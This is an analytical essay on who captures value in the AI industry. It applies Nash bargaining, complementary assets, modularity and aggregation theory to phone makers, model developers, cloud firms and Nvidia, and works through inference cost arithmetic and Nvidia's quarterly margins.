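# Who captures the value in AI: owners of devices and distribution versus suppliers of computing hardware

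## The layers of the AI industry and what bargaining power is

Artificial intelligence reaches most people through a chain of companies. Some design and manufacture chips, some rent out data centres full of those chips, some train the models, and some own the phones, app stores and apps that people already use. Each company makes its money from others in the chain or from the public, and each would like to pay its suppliers less and charge its customers more. Most of the argument about who will end up with the money concerns two groups. One is the suppliers of computing hardware, above all the American chip designer Nvidia. The other is the few companies, including Apple and Google, that control distribution, meaning the route to users.

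### The chain behind one question

When someone asks the assistant on a phone which train to catch for a dentist's appointment, the phone and its operating system handle the question first. They turn the speech into text, find the appointment in the calendar, and pick a model to write the answer, either a small one on the phone or a large one in a data centre. The owner paid once for the phone and pays nothing for the question, so the phone maker has to fund the assistant from the sale or from its other income. Some of that other income comes from companies that pay for default placement, which means being the service a phone uses unless its owner changes it. Google, for instance, pays Apple for default placement in Apple's browser.

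The same person could have opened an app instead, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or a travel app with an assistant inside. The user may pay a monthly subscription, and if the sale goes through the phone's app store, the store's owner usually keeps a commission. An app company without its own model pays a model developer, a company that trains general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Developers commonly charge by the token, a unit of text of roughly three quarters of an English word. Phone makers can be customers too. Apple has a deal to pay Google for the use of its Gemini models in Apple's assistant, Siri, while Google pays Apple for access to its users.

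The developer pays for two kinds of computing. Training creates a model before anyone uses it, and inference runs the finished model each time someone asks it something. The question about the train adds only to the inference bill. The amount is tiny, but the developer pays a similar amount for every question anyone asks.

Most developers rent the computers for both from cloud companies, and the contracts are large. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) collects some of the terms. Under an April 2026 amendment, OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, while Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share. According to a Reuters report that Peterson cites, Anthropic had taken on at least $518 billion of infrastructure obligations over about a decade and must pay about 80 percent of that regardless of usage. *Anthropic's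 growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, November 2026) gives a larger total from the company's securities filing, about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

Some of this money returns to the cloud companies that invest it. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes how a cloud company buys a stake in a developer, which then spends much of the cash on computing from the same company, at the high margins of a large cloud business. The paper's April 2026 figures are $8 billion invested by Amazon in Anthropic and a widely reported $13 billion or so by Microsoft in OpenAI. Anthropic also committed to buying Amazon's Trainium chips. If the developer does well, the cloud company gains from both its stake and its computing sales, and it still gets some revenue if the developer's shares turn out to be worth little.

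Cloud companies in turn spend heavily on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI. Nvidia sells the best-known ones, and its unusually high margins are why hardware figures so much in this debate. Google and Amazon also have custom chips, which are accelerators that a large buyer designs for itself or has another firm design. Nvidia owns no chip factories, so it pays contract manufacturers, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, to make its chips. These manufacturers buy their machines from a few equipment makers, such as ASML in the Netherlands.

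An accelerator also needs memory beside it, usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM is DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones, stacked in layers for speed. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all HBM. They also sell DRAM to phone makers, who therefore compete with data centres for memory.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes the industry as a network rather than a simple chain, because some links run in loops and many organisations hold several roles at once. Google, the extreme case, designs accelerators, runs a cloud, trains models and owns Android, the operating system on most of the world's phones. The study extracted links among about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents from November 2022 to October 2026. Coverage is thickest around the 36 large model providers where the search began, and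 private contracts seldom leave a public trace. The map shows who depends on whom much better than it shows how much they pay.

### Outside options and the equal split

Bargaining power is the ability to win a large share of the value that a deal creates. It depends largely on a company's outside option, the economists' term for the best alternative it has if negotiations fail. A company that would lose little by walking away can refuse a bad price.

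The usual rule for turning outside options into a price comes from the mathematician John Nash. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, imagined two rational bargainers of equal skill who know each other's preferences. He set three conditions for a reasonable outcome. No other deal should leave both sides better off. Removing options that the two would not have chosen should change nothing. And if the two are in identical positions, they should come out equal. Only one rule meets all three: choose the deal that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible, counting each gain from the point of no cooperation. When the parties can settle up in money, this becomes very simple. If there is a joint gain G to divide and one side takes x, the product is x(G − x), which is largest when x is half of G. So each side gets its outside option plus half the joint gain:

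**share of A = outside option of A + ½ × (total value of the deal − outside option of A − outside option of B)**

In a hypothetical example of the formula, the best model on the market is worth $10 billion a year to a phone maker, through extra sales and customers who stay, and the second-best is worth $8 billion. Each costs its developer $0.5 billion a year to serve. Several companies sell models of the second-best quality, and competition has pushed their price down to $0.5 billion a year.

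If the phone maker takes the second-best model, it keeps 8 − 0.5 = $7.5 billion, which is its outside option. A deal for the best model creates 10 − 0.5 = $9.5 billion for the two companies together. If the developer earns nothing from these phones without a deal, the joint gain from using the best model is 9.5 − 7.5 = $2 billion. Each side gets half, so the phone maker pays $1.5 billion a year, which covers the $0.5 billion cost and leaves the developer with $1 billion of the $10 billion its model is worth.

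If the second-best model is worth only $2 billion, the outside option drops to $1.5 billion, the joint gain rises to $8 billion, and the price becomes $4.5 billion. The best model is as good as before, so the extra $3 billion a year comes entirely from its rivals being weaker.

| Situation (billions of dollars a year) | Phone maker's outside option | Joint gain | Price | Phone maker keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
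| Second-best model worth 8 | 7.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| Second-best model worth 2 | 1.5 | 8 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| No other model at all | 0 | 9.5 | 5.25 | 4.75 |
| Second-best worth 8, but the developer would earn 1 without the deal | 7.5 | 1 | 2 | 8 |

The bottom row adds an outside option for the developer, since some phone owners might download its app and subscribe if the phone maker chose another model. This raises the price by half a billion dollars, which is one reason for a developer to want its own users.

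*The Added-Value Theory of Business*, by Adam Brandenburger and Barry Nalebuff in strategy+business, treats creating value as cooperative and capturing it as competitive. It defines a company's added value as the total value with the company in the game minus the total value without it. For example, laptops need glass for their screens, so glass as a whole is worth as much as laptops are. But several firms make the glass, and computer makers would hardly notice if any one of them vanished, so each firm's added value is a few pennies per machine. Similarly, an AI assistant is useless without a model, but you can infer very little from that about the price of any particular model.

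In the phone example, the best developer's added value is $2 billion, the amount by which the total shrinks if it leaves. Brandenburger and Stuart show in *Value-Based Business Strategy* that, under certain conditions, a firm can capture at most its added value. That puts the price between $0.5 billion and $2.5 billion. An equal split gives the midpoint, $1.5 billion, which is reasonable if neither side negotiates better than the other.

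The makers of the second-best model have an added value of zero and earn nothing. Without them, though, the phone maker would pay $5.25 billion a year for the best model instead of $1.5 billion. Their presence saves it $3.75 billion even though it never buys from them, so a large buyer has good reason to keep a spare supplier in business.

The phrase "outside option" can mislead in real contract negotiations, because the fallback that matters depends on why the parties want to settle. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) studies two versions of a negotiation in which the parties take turns making offers. In one they want to settle because delay hurts them, and in the other because the talks might break down. Both versions approach Nash's split as that pressure becomes very small, but with different fallbacks in the formula. The fallback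 is what each side earns during the talks if the pressure comes from delay, and what each would be left with after a breakdown if it comes from that risk.

A rival's offer that the phone maker could accept, but has not, works differently. *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989) tested the prediction that such an offer affects the deal only if the bargainer would really leave and take it. In the laboratory, this prediction performed well compared with the conventional one.

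This changes the numbers for the phone maker. Suppose its phones have no assistant while it negotiates, so both sides earn nothing until they sign. An even split of the $9.5 billion would give the phone maker $4.75 billion. It would leave rather than accept that, because it can get $7.5 billion from the second-best model. The developer therefore has to leave it with $7.5 billion, which makes the price $2.5 billion, the top of the range. If the second-best model is worth only $2 billion, the phone maker would get $1.5 billion by switching, so its threat to leave is not credible and the price is $5.25 billion, the same as with no rival. If the phone maker already has the original second-best model running on its phones, it earns $7.5 billion during the talks and pays a price of $1.5 billion. On these assumptions, having the alternative installed is worth $1 billion a year more than being able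 to install it.

### Complementary assets

The formula takes outside options as given. Three older ideas, often raised in arguments about AI, try to explain why only some companies have good ones.

The economist David Teece published the oldest of them in 1986. *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of that paper, starts with the British company EMI, which developed the CAT scanner and brought it to the United States in 1973. The scanner was the greatest advance in radiology since the discovery of X-rays. But hospitals needed training and servicing to use it, and EMI could offer little of either. General Electric and a smaller firm, Technicare, already had sales and service operations in hospitals and the skill to build their own scanners. EMI had lost its lead by 1978. In 1979, its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention, and the collapse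 of the scanner business forced EMI to turn to a rescuer.

EMI lacked what Teece calls complementary assets, meaning the manufacturing, marketing, service and distribution that turn an invention into sales. He sorts these assets by whether they and the invention depend on each other. A generic asset, such as an ordinary shoe factory, serves many products, and an inventor can hire one on decent terms. With a specialised asset, only one of the two depends on the other, while with a cospecialised asset both do, as with container ships and container ports.

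He argues that the owner of the asset needed to sell an invention has the advantage if the invention is easy to copy and the asset is specialised and scarce. In the rare case where the owner has an airtight monopoly over the asset, it could conceivably take all the profit. An inventor with strong patents or well-kept secrets is much safer, because it has time to build or buy the assets it lacks.

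In AI, Teece's reasoning depends heavily on how easily competitors can match a model. In the phone example, the difference between $10 billion and $8 billion measures this. If the difference is usually small, the reasoning favours whoever controls the scarce assets needed alongside the model. It does not favour phones over chips, because Teece names both distribution and specialised manufacturing as frequent bottlenecks. In AI, the candidates include the default assistant on a billion phones and the factories that can make advanced accelerators and memory.

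Peterson applies Teece to the model developers and then asks how much of the gains they would have to keep to be worth what investors paid. OpenAI's March 2026 funding round valued it at $852 billion. Working backwards from that valuation with a 15 percent annual discount rate, Peterson calculates that OpenAI needs about $1.32 trillion of revenue in the tenth year if it eventually keeps 25 percent of its revenue as free cash after paying for computing, partners and everything else. If it keeps 40 percent, it needs $797 billion. Peterson also documents signs that developers are looking beyond selling access, for example to royalties on drugs that their models help to discover. In Teece's terms, they would be seeking a share of the profit that otherwise goes to the owners of laboratories, sales forces and factories.

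### Profits that move to the next layer, and the IBM PC

Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School was more interested in how the most profitable layer changes over time. In a March 2004 talk, transcribed in Asymco's *Ten years ago* (2014), he argued that while a product is not good enough for its customers, the profit goes to the company that designs the whole system, because only a tightly integrated design gets the most out of the technology. Once the product is more than good enough, customers stop paying extra for improvement and start to want speed, convenience and choice. The product then becomes modular, built from standard parts that any competitor can buy, so the assembler has nothing special to sell and its layer becomes a commodity. Profit moves to an adjacent layer that used to be a commodity, the one supplying the parts that still limit performance.

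Christensen's main example was computers. In the early decades IBM had 70 percent of the market and made 95 percent of the profit, while its suppliers made next to none. Christensen, Raynor and Verlinden recount in *Skate to Where the Money Will Be* that in the early 1980s IBM chose to buy the operating system and processor for its personal computer from Microsoft and Intel, which went on to capture most of the industry's profits.

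Teece had cited the same machine as a success. IBM assembled the PC from ordinary parts and published the technical details, which led other firms to make software and add-ons for it. At least 3,000 of these products existed by the middle of 1983, and IBM had shipped more than 500,000 PCs by the end of 1984. Teece credited IBM's name, service and access to shops, which are all complementary assets, and thought the return on the investment must have been attractive even after clones appeared.

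The two verdicts are compatible because Teece was judging the first few years and Christensen the decade that followed. The openness that brought so much software to the PC also made IBM replaceable, since a customer could buy a Compaq instead and keep every program. Nobody could give up Microsoft's operating system or an Intel-compatible processor without losing those programs. This switching cost, what a buyer must spend or give up to change supplier, protected Microsoft and Intel but not IBM. In the formula, each new clone maker improved Microsoft's outside option in its dealings with IBM, while IBM's outside option got worse as people wrote more PC programs.

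Applying Christensen's theory to AI means asking which layer is still not good enough. If most people find several models equally good for everyday questions, model developers are in the position of the PC assemblers, and profit should move to an adjacent layer. It could move down to chips if speed and cost per answer limit the product, or up to the assistant that can read the user's messages and calendar if the product lacks context. If people still notice and pay for a better model, the developers keep their position, and companies that design model, app and hardware together have an edge. The theory therefore yields a prediction only after somebody has judged what users care about, which is difficult.

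Christensen's own record shows how hard this is to predict. In the same talk, he forecast that phone handsets would become modular and that the money would move away from them. Most phone makers did end up assembling similar parts around Google's Android, but Apple, which kept the hardware and the operating system together, did not fit the forecast.

Even before the iPhone, device makers differed in how much value they captured. *Who profits from innovation in global value chains?* (Dedrick, Kraemer and Linden, 2010) found that Apple captured a great deal of the value in its iPod, while makers of notebook PCs kept a more modest share of theirs. Its explanations include complementary assets and bargaining power. In *What Clayton Christensen Got Wrong*, Ben Thompson, an analyst who writes the newsletter Stratechery, accepts Christensen's account of how inferior new technologies overtake established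 ones. He rejects the part of the theory about the low end of a market, on which he says the mistaken critique of Apple rested.

A different argument reaches a similar forecast for chips. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) applies Ronald Coase's point that a monopolist selling a durable good competes with its own future prices, because buyers who expect the price to fall have a reason to wait. Old accelerators also keep working and can be resold. The paper concludes that chip sellers capture the value now, but that their margins will shrink as supply catches up and the second-hand market grows. Value would then pass to tokens, which users consume at once and cannot resell, and a cloud company that owns everything from the chip to the token would gain the most. The argument is weakest in its assumption that buyers can wait. A developer that delays buying accelerators for a year may lose its customers,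 and as long as that is true, the seller can hold its price.

### Aggregation theory

Thompson's own theory, set out in Stratechery's *Aggregation Theory*, concerns the companies nearest to the user. He divides any consumer market into suppliers, distributors and users, and argues that the large profits go to whoever monopolises one of the three or combines two. Before the internet, distribution was expensive. A newspaper owned the presses and delivery vans, so it could also control the writers and collect the advertising money. The internet made it free to distribute digital goods and very cheap to deal directly with millions of customers. Distributors now win by offering the best experience rather than by locking up suppliers. A better experience attracts users, and the users attract suppliers, who improve the experience further.

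Thompson calls such companies aggregators. Google is his earliest example. It split publications into single pages and became the place where people look for them. Uber did something similar with drivers and Airbnb with spare rooms. The suppliers become interchangeable, the aggregator often pays them nothing, and the market tends towards one winner.

In AI, this favours whoever people turn to when they have a question. Models, websites and shops would be suppliers behind that one point of contact. A phone maker might fill this role by sending each request to whichever model is cheapest or best that day, as in the phone-maker example with a strong outside option. OpenAI might also fill it if people make a habit of opening ChatGPT whatever phone they own.

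Thompson's reasoning gives some grounds for doubting phone makers' bargaining power. Default placement is valuable because the route to the user is still narrow and depends on which button or voice command comes first. In this respect, default placement is more like a newspaper's delivery vans than Google's search engine. If users will take a few extra steps to reach an assistant they prefer, the device owner has less to sell.

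The theory fits AI's costs poorly. Google could send a reader to one more web page for almost nothing, and the publisher had already paid for the writing. But each AI answer requires new computation, and longer or more careful answers require more. Gaining another hundred million users therefore raises an assistant's inference bill, and much of that money goes to cloud companies and the makers of accelerators and memory.

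## How growing everyday use changes the demand for chips

Growing spending on inference, the running of finished models, does not guarantee chip suppliers a larger share of the money. Inference puts different demands on hardware than training does, and it may leave buyers freer to change supplier. How much this matters depends partly on how much of the world's AI computing is already inference.

### How much AI computing is inference

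Investor reports often state that inference makes up two thirds of all AI computing, up from one third in 2023. One such report, Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026), supports the claim only with a footnote to an earnings call by CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out accelerators. CoreWeave has said that more than half of its fleet serves inference, but that figure covers only its own chips. The consulting firm Deloitte published the same series, with half in 2025 and a prediction of two thirds for 2026, and also gave a single source.

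That source is the World Economic Forum's *Scaling AI without breaking the grid* (2025), an opinion article by Rodrigo Liang, the head of the chip company SambaNova. Liang wrote that training outweighed inference by about two to one in 2023, that there was an "emerging consensus" that the two would be level in 2025, and that inference would dominate from 2026. He named no source for the consensus and gave no figure for 2026. The two-thirds figure seems to be a forecast that later reports repeated as a measurement.

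The evidence is better for individual developers. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates trends in AI from company disclosures and press reports. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to inference and half to research and training, which took the larger share in 2024. For Anthropic, Epoch AI used press reports of $4.1 billion spent on training in 2025 and a 40 percent gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what a company sold. On $4.5 billion of revenue, that margin implies $2.7 billion of inference costs, or 40 percent of combined spending on training and inference.

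These companies do not represent all AI computing worldwide. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. The rest includes systems that choose advertisements, which presumably use more computing for inference than for training.

McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads* forecasts that inference will take more than 40 percent of global data-centre power demand in 2030, after growing 35 percent a year. That demand includes ordinary computing, so the forecast does not contradict the figure of two thirds for AI computing alone. Working backwards from McKinsey's numbers puts inference at about 20 of the 44 gigawatts that AI used in 2025, or around 45 percent. About half therefore seems a reasonable estimate for 2025. Two thirds in 2026 is possible, but none of these sources measured it.

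Training and inference also overlap. In reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily, a model writes many answers, a program scores them, and the training software adjusts the model towards the better ones. Writing those answers is the same work as inference, even if a company books it as research. Hardware that is good at inference is therefore useful in training too.

### Token volumes and prices

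In the spring of 2026, Google reported processing about 1.2 billion tokens a second across its services. The newsletter Exponential View estimated that all providers together processed 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), which compares these counts with the supply of chips, finds that both counts had been growing about tenfold a year. According to Activant Capital, Amazon told investors that its cloud had served more tokens in the first quarter of 2026 than in its entire earlier history. If growth were steady, that would require the number served to at least double every quarter, or grow at least sixteenfold a year.

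Token counts are a loose guide to the demand for chips. They usually include the tokens a model reads, which take much less computing to process than the ones it writes. They also count a token from a small model that summarises search results the same as one from the most expensive model on sale.

Meanwhile, the cost of reaching a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI. That range is too wide to estimate the decline for any particular use, but even a ninefold drop each year is very fast.

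Customers see much less of this decline if they always buy the newest model. In May 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot charged $4 per million output tokens for its Kimi K2.6, which scored about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5 had in August 2025. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much. Activant Capital studied usage on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, and found that a model's intelligence ranking predicted how much people used it, but its value for money did not. OpenRouter handles only 5 to 10 percent of the world's tokens and attracts many start-ups, so large firms may be more careful about spending. Uber, for example, capped each engineer's spending at $1,500 a month per tool after using up its annual AI coding budget by April.

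Total spending has kept rising. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls this a Jevons paradox, in which a resource becomes cheaper to use and people use so much more of it that total spending rises. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, though part of that paid for training.

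### What one answer needs from the hardware

The cost of an answer depends on how fast the accelerator calculates and how fast it fetches data from its memory. In its newsletter on the compute crunch, Epoch AI works through the example of Kimi K2.6 running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The model has a trillion weights, the numbers set in training, and uses about 32 billion of them for each token. At half a byte each, all the weights together take up 500 gigabytes. The rack can perform 720 quadrillion low-precision operations a second and read 576 terabytes a second from its memory. The example request has a prompt of 8,000 tokens, about 6,000 words, and an answer of 1,000 tokens.

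The rack first processes all 8,000 tokens of the prompt at once. Each token needs two operations for every weight in use, so the prompt needs about 512 trillion operations, which take the rack 0.7 milliseconds. Comparing the tokens with one another brings the total to about 1 millisecond. The rack fetches the weights only once for the whole prompt, so its calculating speed limits how fast this step runs. It stores its intermediate results in a part of memory called the KV cache so that it does not have to process the prompt again.

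Writing is different because each token depends on the one before. For every new token, the processors must fetch the weights again, along with the user's cache. Fetching 500 gigabytes takes 0.87 milliseconds, and the calculation for one user's token takes less than a thousandth of that. If the rack served a single user, its processors would spend almost all their time waiting for memory.

The remedy is batching, which means answering many users together so that one fetch of the weights serves them all. Over a whole answer, each additional user adds about 0.5 milliseconds of memory traffic for their own cache and 1.5 milliseconds of calculation. The software also uses the processors' idle moments to read new prompts. A batch of B users then takes roughly 869 + 0.5B milliseconds for memory or 1.5B milliseconds for calculation, whichever is longer. The two times are equal at about 870 users.

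Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Anthropic paid about $1.95 an hour in 2024 to rent the equivalent of one H100, an older Nvidia chip, and counts one GB200 as 2.53 H100s. At $2 an hour per H100 equivalent, a rack of 72 GB200s costs about $364 an hour to rent, or 10 cents a second. Prices in late 2026 may differ, and the costs in the table would change in proportion.

| Users in the batch | Time for the batch (seconds) | Output tokens per second | Chip cost per million output tokens |
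|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 1,150 | $88 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 109,000 | $0.93 |
| 870 | 1.3 | 667,000 | $0.15 |
| 2,000 | 3.0 | 667,000 | $0.15 |

Once a batch exceeds 870 users, the processors are fully busy, so adding more users only makes everyone wait longer. Companies with many customers can fill their racks, while a small provider with the same hardware and model may pay several times as much per token.

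Real racks run slower than their specifications. Epoch AI compared its formulas with 111 test runs and concluded that processors reach about 65 percent of their rated speed and memory about 30 percent. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them in a single pass, recovers some of the loss. With both adjustments, Epoch AI estimates that the rack produces 400,000 output tokens a second, or 1.44 billion an hour. At $364 an hour for the rack, a million output tokens cost about 25 cents, including the cost of reading the prompts.

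Longer prompts raise the cost sharply, because the processors have to compare each new token with everything before it and fetch a larger cache. Epoch AI estimates that the world's chips of this generation could produce 20 billion output tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts, which are common when an AI agent works through a large body of code. In the example, the same factor of 40 would raise the cost from 25 cents to $10 per million tokens. Idle hours also raise the cost, and a rack that is busy a third of the time costs three times as much per token as one that is always busy. Long prompts and idle hours probably account for much of the gap between 25 cents and Moonshot's price of $4, which Epoch AI guesses is close to cost.

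Because the writing stage depends so much on memory speed, part of what buyers spend on inference goes to the three makers of high-bandwidth memory. Their limited output has also left phone makers short of DRAM.

### Easier switching against scarce capacity

Inference is easier to move between chips than training. Developers run their largest training jobs on thousands of tightly linked chips, and one failed part can spoil weeks of work. A finished model can run on a single rack and repeats a fairly short list of operations, so a buyer can test a rival's chips on a small part of its traffic.

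The main obstacle is software. Much of the world's AI software relies on CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its chips. It uses kernels, small programs that tell a chip's cores how to carry out one operation. Specialists tune kernels by hand for each new chip and each new model design. Activant Capital expects the cost of this work to fall. The start-up Wafer AI used AI agents to configure a model for chips from AMD, Nvidia's main direct competitor, and took first place in a public ranking for that hardware. Such tuning used to take engineers weeks. Tri Dao, who created one of the most widely used kernels, thinks AI will learn to write good ones within a year or two.

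Meanwhile, Nvidia is improving its own software. On the H100, Dao's kernel reached 60 percent of the chip's theoretical speed for one important operation, while Nvidia's library reached 32 percent. On the next generation of chips, the figures were 72 and 55 percent, and Nvidia soon adopted the same techniques. These improvements give customers less reason to write their own code or switch to another supplier.

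The largest buyers have already moved part of their work to other chips. Anthropic uses Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, and according to Epoch AI, Trainium chips plausibly made up more than half of its fleet at the end of 2025. Most of Anthropic's computing spending that year went to research and training, so some of that work probably ran on Amazon's chips too, which suggests that a company this size can switch chips for more than inference.

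Inference strengthens chip suppliers because it recurs and grows with use. A developer can postpone a training run, but its customers expect answers right away. Anthropic already schedules training around peak hours, according to Axios, and has reduced its customers' quotas at busy times. In the third quarter of 2026 it also had to buy capacity at short notice. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that these purchases turned the previous quarter's operating profit of $974 million into a loss, on revenue of $17 billion. If Rijo and Epoch AI are counting the same things, short-term purchases were about half of Anthropic's computing bill that quarter.

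How long the shortage will last is uncertain. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing about 3.4 times a year, while tokens were growing tenfold. By November it had found that capacity for the long, multi-step tasks of AI agents was growing faster, rising 4.6 times in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6 times.

According to the May analysis, Nvidia's latest chips at the end of 2025 could in principle have served every token in the world with a model like Kimi K2.6, if the prompts were short or of medium length. Larger models, longer prompts and research that competes for the same chips strain the supply. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as Apple or Meta staff, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. With the longest prompts, those Nvidia chips could supply about 500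 million a second.

A hypothetical example combines the two effects. Suppose an Nvidia system earns its buyer $100 and costs Nvidia $25 to make, so a sale creates $75 of value. A rival's system earns the buyer $80, sells for $30 and costs $15 to switch to, so buying it would leave the buyer with $35, its outside option. The joint gain from dealing with Nvidia is therefore $75 − $35 = $40. If the two sides split this equally, each gets $20, and Nvidia's price is its $25 cost plus $20, or $45.

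| Situation (dollars per system) | Buyer's outside option | Joint gain | Price | Nvidia's gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival available, switching costs 15 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 44% |
| Rival available, switching costs 3 | 47 | 28 | 39 | 36% |
| Rival sold out, no other choice | 0 | 75 | 62.50 | 60% |

Easier switching lowers the price by $6, and free switching would lower it by only $7.50, while a sold-out rival raises it by $17.50. Scarcity has the larger effect here because it leaves the buyer with no alternative, whereas switching costs only make the alternative less attractive.

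The two effects also interact. If switching costs $3 but the buyer thinks the rival has only a 74 percent chance of delivering, the buyer's outside option is worth about $35 on average and the price returns to roughly $45. The one-in-four risk of going without chips cancels the whole benefit of easier switching, so large buyers have a reason to reserve a rival's capacity in advance or build their own.

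The result changes if the alternative counts only when the buyer would take it, the rule that did well in the outside-option experiment. An even split of the $75 gives the buyer $37.50, which is more than the $35 it would get from the rival with the $15 switching cost. The buyer therefore has no credible threat to leave, and the price is $62.50 whether or not the rival has stock. If switching costs only $3, the buyer could get $47 from the rival, so Nvidia has to drop its price to $53. Under this rule, falling switching costs don't affect the price until the threat to leave becomes credible, after which they affect it a good deal.

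One of the two effects may also outlast the other. New factories can end a shortage, but a buyer that has made its software run on several kinds of chip should keep much of the saving in switching costs. In late 2026 the shortage seems to be the stronger influence, and chip suppliers' position would look weaker if supply caught up.

### Who gains when computing gets cheaper

If chips do become cheaper, the savings could stay with model developers, pass to the companies that build products on their models, or reach the public. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025) study this with an economic model in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*. One developer supplies two competing firms, much as OpenAI supplies Harvey and Thomson Reuters, which both sell AI assistants to lawyers. The firms pay the developer for fine-tuning (training its model further on their own data) and for inference each time a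 customer uses their product.

The developer moves first and sets both prices. Each firm then chooses how much data to use, and every unit of data raises the quality of its product by one unit. The firm's cost of preparing the data and the developer's computing cost both grow with the square of the amount of data. The firms then see each other's quality and set their own prices. Customers respond to each product's price and quality, and to how these compare with the rival's.

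As fine-tuning compute gets cheaper, the developer's profit always rises. So does consumer surplus, the difference between what customers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay. The two firms that buy fine-tuning lose profit at first and gain only after the cost of compute falls below a certain point. Cheaper compute leads the developer to cut its fine-tuning price, and both firms buy more fine-tuning to keep up with each other. They also spend more on data, and the developer may raise the price of inference because better products attract more use. When compute is expensive, the firms buy little fine-tuning, so the price cut saves them too little to offset these added costs.

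Putting numbers into the model's formulas shows how uneven the gains are. In one example, the strength of price competition, the strength of quality competition and the cost of preparing data are all set to 1. Lowering the computing cost coefficient from 8 to 3 then raises the developer's profit by 7 percent and consumer surplus by 15 percent, but reduces each firm's profit by about 2 percent. Lowering it further, from 3 to 0.5, raises the developer's profit by 17 percent, consumer surplus by 36 percent and each firm's profit by 10 percent.

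Several assumptions favour the developer. It has no competitors and sets its prices without negotiating, so the firms must accept those prices or stay out of the market. If they could switch to a similar model from another developer, the developer would find it harder to raise the inference price. The falling cost applies only to fine-tuning, and inference is assumed to cost the developer nothing, which leaves out the expense that grows with everyday use.

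The model also has no chip supplier, so cheaper computing is an outside assumption. But the reason computing gets cheaper matters a great deal to Nvidia. If rivals force it to accept a smaller margin, much of the developer's gain is Nvidia's loss. But if each new chip does more work for the same money, Nvidia can keep its margin and may sell more chips as usage grows.

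## Nvidia's margins as demand moves to inference

Nvidia's accounts show little sign that it is giving up margin, as it should be by now if inference has made it easier for buyers to leave. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, its gross margin was 74.8 percent, up from 73.4 percent a year earlier. Revenue rose from $57.0 billion to $115.8 billion over the same period. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of the latest quarter's revenue, and operating income, after research and administrative costs, was $77.5 billion.

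### Three years of margins

The October quarter of 2023 is a useful starting point because the boom that followed ChatGPT was already under way. Morningstar put Nvidia's revenue in that quarter at $18.1 billion and its adjusted margin, which leaves out some costs, at 75 percent. The other past figures come from Nvidia's February results (Nvidia, 2026), its *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2026 Results* and its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*. The forecast comes from Nvidia's November filing, as summarised in secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

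| Quarter ending | Revenue (billions of dollars) | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 18.1 | 75% (adjusted) |
| October 2024 | 35.1 | 74.6% |
| January 2025 | 39.3 | 73.0% |
| April 2025 | 44.1 | 60.5% |
| July 2025 | 46.7 | 72.4% |
| October 2025 | 57.0 | 73.4% |
| January 2026 | 68.1 | 75.0% |
| April 2026 | 81.6 | 74.9% |
| July 2026 | 96.2 | 75.0% |
| October 2026 | 115.8 | 74.8% |
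| January 2027 (forecast) | 130 | 71–72% |

The April 2025 figure is low because Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge after the US government began to require export licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for China. The charge was unrelated to inference, and without it the margin would have been about 71 percent. Nvidia credits the recovery since then to a better mix of products, as Blackwell Ultra systems made up more of its sales.

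Nvidia's revenue grew more than sixfold in three years, and apart from the H20 charge its margin stayed within about four percentage points of 75 percent. Inference grew quickly over the same period, reaching about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025. This is imperfect evidence about inference margins because Nvidia does not report training and inference revenue separately (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). But Nvidia sells the same racks for both uses and would struggle to charge the two groups of buyers different prices. If inference buyers could force the price down, training buyers would probably pay less too, and the overall margin would fall.

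Nvidia expects its margin to slip. In November 2025, on Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), its finance chief, Colette Kress, said the company was working to hold the margin in the mid-seventies. By August 2026, on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), she expected it to fall to a low of 71 to 72 percent in the quarter ending January 2027, then rise to 72 to 73 percent in fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028. She blamed memory prices, which had risen more than Nvidia expected. Nvidia's own price increases take effect only after the January quarter.

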